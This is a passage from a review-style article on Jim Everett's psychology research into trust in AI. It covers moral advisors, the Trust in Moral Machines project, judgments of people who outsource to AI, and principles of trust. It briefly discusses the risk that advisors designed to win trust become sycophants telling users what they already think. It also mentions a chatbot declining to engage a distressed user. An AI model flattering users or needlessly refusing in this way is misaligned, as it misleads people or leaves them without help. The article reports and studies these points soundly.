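The last row contrasts with the work on leaders, who had gained trust by endorsing impartial beneficence. Myers and Everett thought an advisor might gain trust in the same way, since impartiality could be part of the job. But participants preferred the advisor who favoured the mother or the schoolchild, mostly because they shared that preference.

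Agreement could explain much of the pattern in the table. Utilitarian advisors did better only where most participants shared their view, as Bostyn and colleagues would predict. Myers and Everett therefore repeated the analysis, adjusting for how closely each participant's opinion matched the advice. Agreement strongly predicted trust, with standardized coefficients of about 0.5 to 0.6. After the adjustment, participants still trusted utilitarian advisors less in the dilemmas about harm, but the coefficients for the type of advice were only about 0.1.

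The evidence for this remaining penalty is probably weaker than the paper's test statistics suggest. For impartial beneficence, the reported effect of the type of advice has an F statistic of 74, which would be overwhelming evidence of an effect, and a p value of .86, which would be almost no evidence. Both can't come from the same test. One likely explanation is that the F statistics measure the effect of advice before the adjustment for agreement. If so, the F statistics for the dilemmas about harm have the same problem, and the small coefficients are a better guide.

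The penalty also seems to have depended on whether participants agreed with the advice. Judging by the coefficients, agreement mattered more for utilitarian advisors than for non-utilitarian ones, so the non-utilitarian advisors' advantage was larger among participants who disagreed with the advice than among those who agreed.

The results do not show that people hold utilitarian advice against AI in particular, though the paper's title could suggest it. The overall penalty for utilitarian advice did not differ reliably between human and AI advisors in either study (p = .059 in Study 1 and .129 in Study 2, where a value below .05 is the usual threshold). One analysis did find a difference. In Study 2's dilemmas about harm, after the adjustment for agreement, utilitarian advice lowered trust in human advisors more than trust in AI advisors (p = .019). The difference in Study 1, which narrowly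 missed the threshold, was in the same direction. An earlier experiment by Young and Monroe (2019), on a self-driving car, had also found that people trusted humans more, with no sign that this depended on whether the decision was utilitarian.

The simplest reading is that two separate effects add up. People trust AI advisors somewhat less than human ones, whatever the advice, and they trust advisors who endorse instrumental harm somewhat less, whether the advisor is a human or an AI.

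### What people expect from an AI

Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it again than those who agreed with a human's. Agreeing with a human advisor also raised people's expectation of future agreement more than agreeing with an AI did. Myers and Everett conclude that people are more likely to see good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI.

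They go further, claiming that the more participants agreed with the AI, the more they expected to disagree with it next time. But the tests they report show only that the pattern differed between humans and AI, not that agreeing with an AI lowered expectations of future agreement. The difference was also small, especially in Study 1. And the expectation need not be a bias, because someone who knows little about how an AI reaches its conclusions has a fair reason not to conclude much from one good answer.

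People might expect to disagree with an AI because they think it is erratic or follows principles they reject. Study 2 provided initial evidence on this question, since participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. Studies 3a and 3b tested the two possibilities more directly by showing people how several unlabelled advisors responded as the details of a dilemma changed.

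Study 3a had 189 participants and used the crying baby dilemma again. In one variant, the character would use a pillow instead of his hand, which should make no moral difference. In the other, the baby's death would save 100 people rather than five, arguably a morally relevant change. One advisor rejected the killing every time. A second changed its answer only when the death would save 100 people, and a third only when the character would use a pillow.

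Myers and Everett had predicted that participants would trust the advisor who responded to the larger number most, and think it the most likely to be human. Instead, participants most trusted the advisor who never changed its answer. They thought the advisor who was swayed by the pillow was the most likely to be an AI, which seemed to support the idea that people see AI as erratic. But no advisor in Study 3a was consistently utilitarian, so participants could not choose one. Most participants also thought it wrong to kill the baby even to save 100 people, so they may not have thought it reasonable for an advisor to change its mind because of the larger number.

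Study 3b, with 377 participants, addressed both problems. In the new dilemma, a man has planted explosives in a small company's office and will call off the explosion only if an employee, James, kills a random colleague. Myers and Everett made one irrelevant change, replacing James with a woman called Julie, and one relevant change, raising the number of people saved from five to about 1,000. They also added a fourth advisor, who endorsed the killing in every version.

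This time, 48.5% of participants picked the consistent utilitarian as the likeliest AI, nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing among four advisors. The largest group (38.2%) picked the consistent non-utilitarian as the likeliest human. The second result is less firm, because when participants rated each advisor separately, they did not rate the consistent non-utilitarian as reliably more human than either of the advisors who changed their answers.

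Participants again trusted the consistent non-utilitarian most. Agreement does not explain its lead over the advisor who changed its answer to save 1,000 people, because on average participants agreed with the two about equally. This comparison usefully supplements the statistical adjustments for agreement in Studies 1 and 2. Myers and Everett take the result as evidence that people value consistency. However, participants did not trust the consistent utilitarian reliably more than the advisor who responded to the numbers, so consistency alone was not enough. They may have liked an advisor who never recommends killing anyone. They trusted the advisor who changed its answer for Julie least, even though they disagreed more often with the utilitarian, which suggests that they objected to arbitrary changes of mind.

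Myers and Everett suggest that people may resist moral machines partly because they expect them to be utilitarian. This can be only part of the explanation, because participants in Studies 1 and 2 saw an AI reject the killing and still trusted it less than a human who said the same thing. Perhaps they expected the AI to be more utilitarian on the next problem, but Myers and Everett asked them about future agreement, not about what kind of advice they expected.

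### Good advice and welcome advice

Myers and Everett also argue that developers should want an artificial moral advisor to give good advice and to be trusted enough that people use it. These aims can conflict, because people do not always welcome the best advice. The experiments suggest that an advisor would gain trust by being predictable and by avoiding utilitarian reasoning about harm. But moral problems vary, and Myers and Everett think it plausible that good advice will sometimes be unpredictable or utilitarian. A developer who designs an advisor to win trust could therefore make it less trustworthy.

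The argument requires only that the utilitarian answer is sometimes right, which many non-utilitarians accept. The results also showed that agreement with the advice predicted trust far more strongly than the type of advice did, so the most obvious way to make an advisor popular is to have it tell users what they already think. Myers and Everett recognize this danger and say that the purpose of such systems is to improve people's moral decisions, not to provide "AI-powered sycophants". They add that flattery might not fully succeed, because people who agreed with an AI still doubted that they would agree with it again.

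Myers and Everett see one possible advantage for machines. If people penalize humans more than AI for recommending instrumental harm, an AI could raise options that a human advisor would be reluctant to mention. For instance, a hospital ethicist might hesitate to suggest giving a ventilator to the patient most likely to survive, whereas an AI could suggest it. These experiments offer only weak support for this idea, mainly from the one analysis in Study 2 in which the penalty was larger for humans. They also cite a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people blamed an AI less than a human for a utilitarian decision.

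It is also unclear how well ratings of trust predict what people do with advice. Participants read short descriptions of fictional advisors, which the researchers avoided modeling on ChatGPT so that people would not think too much about tools not designed to give ethical advice. Participants could not ask the advisor questions and had no decision of their own to make. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), whose experiment Myers and Everett describe, used real ChatGPT answers to the trolley dilemma and told some participants that a human had written them. The advice shifted people's judgments about the footbridge case to the same extent whether they believed it came from ChatGPT or a human. The two findings are compatible, since people may trust an AI less than a person and still change their minds because of its advice.

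## The Trust in Moral Machines project, 2024–2026

Everett followed the experiments on artificial moral advisors, an unusual use of AI, with Trust in Moral Machines, a project that covers many more uses, from hospital triage to wedding vows. The European Research Council (ERC), a European Union funding body, awarded him €1.7 million for it through its Starting Grants for early-career researchers. The University of Kent announced the award in November 2022.

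Everett set out to learn which features of an AI lead people to trust it, which differences between people affect that trust, and in which situations people hand moral decisions to a machine. Pullig writes in *Psychologist awarded grant for examining the morality of machines* that Everett also wanted to use the answers to design AI that deserves trust. He planned controlled experiments in nine countries and a new online platform to run experiments around the world in at least three languages.

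The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, now funds the project. After Brexit, Britain's place in Horizon Europe, the EU programme that pays for ERC grants, was uncertain for several years. The British government promised to fund UK-based winners in the meantime through the Horizon Guarantee, and EPSRC took on Everett's grant under that scheme. The five-year project runs from 2024 to 2029, according to the University of Kent's *Our Research*.

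Everett's co-investigator is Edmond Awad of the University of Exeter, who led the development of Moral Machine, a 2016 website that collected people's decisions about dilemmas facing driverless cars. The University of Kent's *The Team* lists two PhD students: Pierce Veitch, who studies AI that makes policy and the leaders who use it, and Tim-Dorian Knöchel, who studies strategic uses of AI. Scott Claessens, a behavioural scientist, and Ethan Landes, a philosopher, are former postdoctoral researchers on the project. Savulescu sits on the advisory board.

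### Outsourcing vows, apologies and code

In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) studied what people think of someone who uses AI, whereas most research on trust in AI is about what people think of the machine. They ran six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. Claessens led the work, analysed the data and wrote the first draft, while Everett supervised, contributed to the design and obtained funding.

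Some tasks were practical, such as writing computer code, a recipe or a daily schedule. Others, such as writing love letters, apologies and wedding vows, were what the team calls socio-relational, meaning that they matter to a relationship. Participants judged both the work and the people who used tools such as ChatGPT to do it, including how caring, authentic, trustworthy and lazy those people seemed. According to the preprint of *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, the team varied whether the person used AI as a tool or handed over the whole task, and whether the person acknowledged using it.

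Outsourcing tasks to AI generally made a bad impression, but far less so for practical tasks than for socio-relational ones. People who used AI for personal messages seemed lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's press release gives the size of these differences.

People who used AI to write personal messages made a worse impression even when the writing was good and they were honest about using AI, according to Collins in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* adds that this penalty remained when users gave good reasons or finished the task themselves. So participants were not reacting only to people who let ChatGPT do everything.

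Being open about using AI may still help. In a study described in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), people who compared open and secret AI use viewed open use more favourably. Someone who admits to using AI for an apology may therefore look better than someone who hides it, but worse than someone who wrote the apology unaided.

Claessens and colleagues explain the results by what people infer from effort. Someone who needs a piece of code mostly wants it to work and has little reason to care how long it took, but the time and thought that go into a wedding vow are evidence of commitment. A vow written by ChatGPT may be just as moving, but it reveals less about the person speaking it. As Everett put it in the press release, using AI for such tasks "makes people think you care less about the task and what it represents". In his earlier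 work with Crockett, participants similarly thought better of a utilitarian who had found the choice difficult.

Results from Paul Conway, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, suggest that people can judge delegating work to AI more harshly than delegating it to a person, a difference that lack of effort alone wouldn't explain. He asked 402 people about a researcher who delegated parts of a project to either a PhD student or a language model. Participants thought delegating to the model was less acceptable (d = −0.78), trusted the researcher less with future projects (−0.80) and expected worse results (−0.85). These differences may not be due only to the use of AI, since a PhD student learns from doing research and may also be better at it. Conway's abstract appears in *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a European Association of Social Psychology (EASP)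 meeting that Everett co-organised.

Those are large effects for a professional task, so even practical uses of AI can harm a person's reputation. Managers also trust employees less when they know an AI tool helped with a task, unless company policy explicitly encourages using AI, according to six studies described by Dolan (2026) in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*. The low penalty for code and schedules may therefore depend on who is judging and what they consider normal.

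### Norms for relationships with AI

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) develops the idea that if people expect different things of a spouse and a colleague, they may also expect different things of an AI companion and an AI assistant. Brian Earp, who worked on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, and Sebastian Porsdam Mann are joint first authors. Everett is one of 62 authors, so the paper is better evidence of a shared research agenda than of his own views.

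The paper builds on a model in which human relationships serve four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each type of relationship has its own norms about these functions, and the norms can differ for the two partners. A boss may give an employee orders, for instance, but not the other way round.

Earp and colleagues illustrate the point with a user who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it would look like a serious fault in a mental health screening tool. A general rule about how chatbots should respond to distress would not account for this difference.

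Human norms may not transfer neatly to AI, because AI differs from people. It doesn't get tired, which makes it more available than any friend, but it probably has no conscious experience, so it may only appear to care. The company that provides the AI is also a third party to the relationship and can change how the AI behaves. Earp and colleagues see benefits in AI's availability and consistency, but worry that users could become dependent on it or bring unrealistic expectations to their relationships with people. The paper offers a theoretical framework, and experiments would be needed to show how far people apply these norms to AI.

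### Six principles of trust in AI

In April 2026, *Nature Reviews Psychology* published the project's most general account of trust in AI, with Everett as lead author. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) proposes six principles as a framework for research, not as fixed rules.

Everett and colleagues first address an objection from philosophers, some of whom consider trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". On this view, trusting someone means relying on their good will or commitments. An AI has neither, so people can only rely on it as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, people may still treat AI as something they can trust, and psychologists can study that. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The reply is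 sound, but the example does little to support it, because people also say they trust their brakes without crediting them with good will.

The first principle is that users infer how trustworthy a system is, often from superficial cues, so their trust may not match how safe and reliable engineers have made it. For example, many AI systems work in ways that people can't inspect, and developers have tried to earn trust by adding explanations of how they work. Studies of whether this succeeds have had mixed results.

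Everett and colleagues also separate perceived trustworthiness (a judgment about the system), trust (a willingness to rely on it) and trusting behaviour. In a cross-cultural preprint that they cite, people reported less trust in AI moral advisors than in human ones, but changed their judgments by a similar amount after advice from either. The same mismatch appears between Myers and Everett's ratings and the ChatGPT experiment by Krügel and colleagues. Widespread use of AI is therefore not evidence that the public trusts it. The trust game, which Everett had used to measure trust between people, is also harder to apply to AI, because an AI playing the receiver is unlikely to value money as a person does.

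Trust also depends on performance and morality. Autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they seem less moral. For chatbots, sincerity matters too, because they have a reputation for stating falsehoods. Yet one widely used questionnaire puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale, so its score mixes the two. The overall score on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has the same weakness.

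The other three principles correspond closely to the three questions in the original grant. Trust depends on the specific AI, so asking people "Do you trust AI?" has limited value. In a preprint covering 20 systems, performance was a stronger indicator of trust than morality for Google Maps, while morality was stronger for autonomous killer drones.

Trust also varies between individuals and cultures. One systematic review found average scores ranging from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gap may reflect who took part or how people in different countries use rating scales. Similar scores can also have different causes. In one comparison, Americans and Indians trusted AI about equally, but the Americans' trust depended more on whether they thought an algorithm would overlook what made them unique.

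Finally, trust can be strategic: people may trust an AI when it suits them. For instance, passengers trust self-driving cars that protect passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. In another experiment, people cheated more in a dice game when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Everett and colleagues say that this principle has received the least attention. The dice game is doubtful support for it because, by their own distinction, delegating to an algorithm is trusting behaviour, which need not involve trust, and people who cheat may simply want deniability.

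The principles are useful mainly as a warning against common shortcuts, such as generalising from one kind of AI to another or treating use as proof of trust. Few researchers would deny the broader point that trust depends on the system, the person and the situation. Everett and colleagues add that findings may become outdated as the technology changes, since the algorithms studied a decade ago were very different from today's chatbots.

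A study led by Paul McKee of Duke University, with Everett as a co-author, asks people in Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States which moral motivations an AI can have, such as seeking good or avoiding harm, and which it needs before they would trust it. The abstract in the EASP programme gives predictions but no results. The pilot has about 100 people per country, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two countries, so it could easily miss smaller differences.

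### When more trust is not better

Everett and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system should match how trustworthy it is, and that more trust is not always better. They cite evidence that people rely too much on AI when making risky financial decisions and when distinguishing enemy fighters from civilians. Even warranted trust, they argue, may not settle whether to use a system. If an AI could teach and grade as well as a human teacher, schools should not necessarily replace teachers with it. They also worry that calling an AI "trustworthy" can shift responsibility from its developers to the machine, or help companies look ethical while avoiding regulation.

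The project's newest work suggests that trust can have political effects. Governments often describe AI development as a race against foreign rivals, and Veitch, Claessens and Everett studied whether this makes people more willing to accept weaker safety rules. They ran four studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In the first, which had 913 participants, people who trusted AI more also supported deregulating it more, as did those who felt more threatened by rival groups. In a later study of 762 other people, messages about rivals' AI development increased feelings of threat but did not increase support for deregulation.

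A final study of 595 people found an effect on less direct measures, such as how far participants would tolerate the removal of regulations. The team concludes that the rhetoric undermines AI regulation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from studies in which the messages never increased explicit support for deregulation, although a government may only need the public to tolerate it.

Everett publicly presents the morality of machines as a question of human psychology as much as engineering. When he won the ERC grant, he said that machines increasingly need "artificial morality" as well as intelligence, and that he wanted to know whether people's trust in them was warranted. The project's home page at the University of Kent describes trust in AI as "at its core, a moral phenomenon". One reason is that people care how and why a system acts, as well as what it can do. Another is that using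 AI affects how others judge the user's character, as in the outsourcing studies. But the claim is broader than the evidence in Everett's own review, in which performance mattered more than morality for a system such as Google Maps.

Everett also takes a small number of consulting and advisory engagements each year. The University of Kent advertises help with understanding why people trust or reject an AI system, testing reactions to particular products, and identifying moral concerns before they cause "reputational or regulatory problems". The offer includes guidance on transparency and accountability, but a company may want people to trust its product whether or not the product deserves it. Everett and colleagues warn in their review that developers can use research on what increases trust to make systems more trusted without making them more trustworthy.

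The university's consulting page lists no clients, and the review lists no competing interests. Public funders and a charity, the Leverhulme Trust, have paid for the main studies. If Everett later evaluates a particular company's AI, readers will need to know whether he has advised that company.
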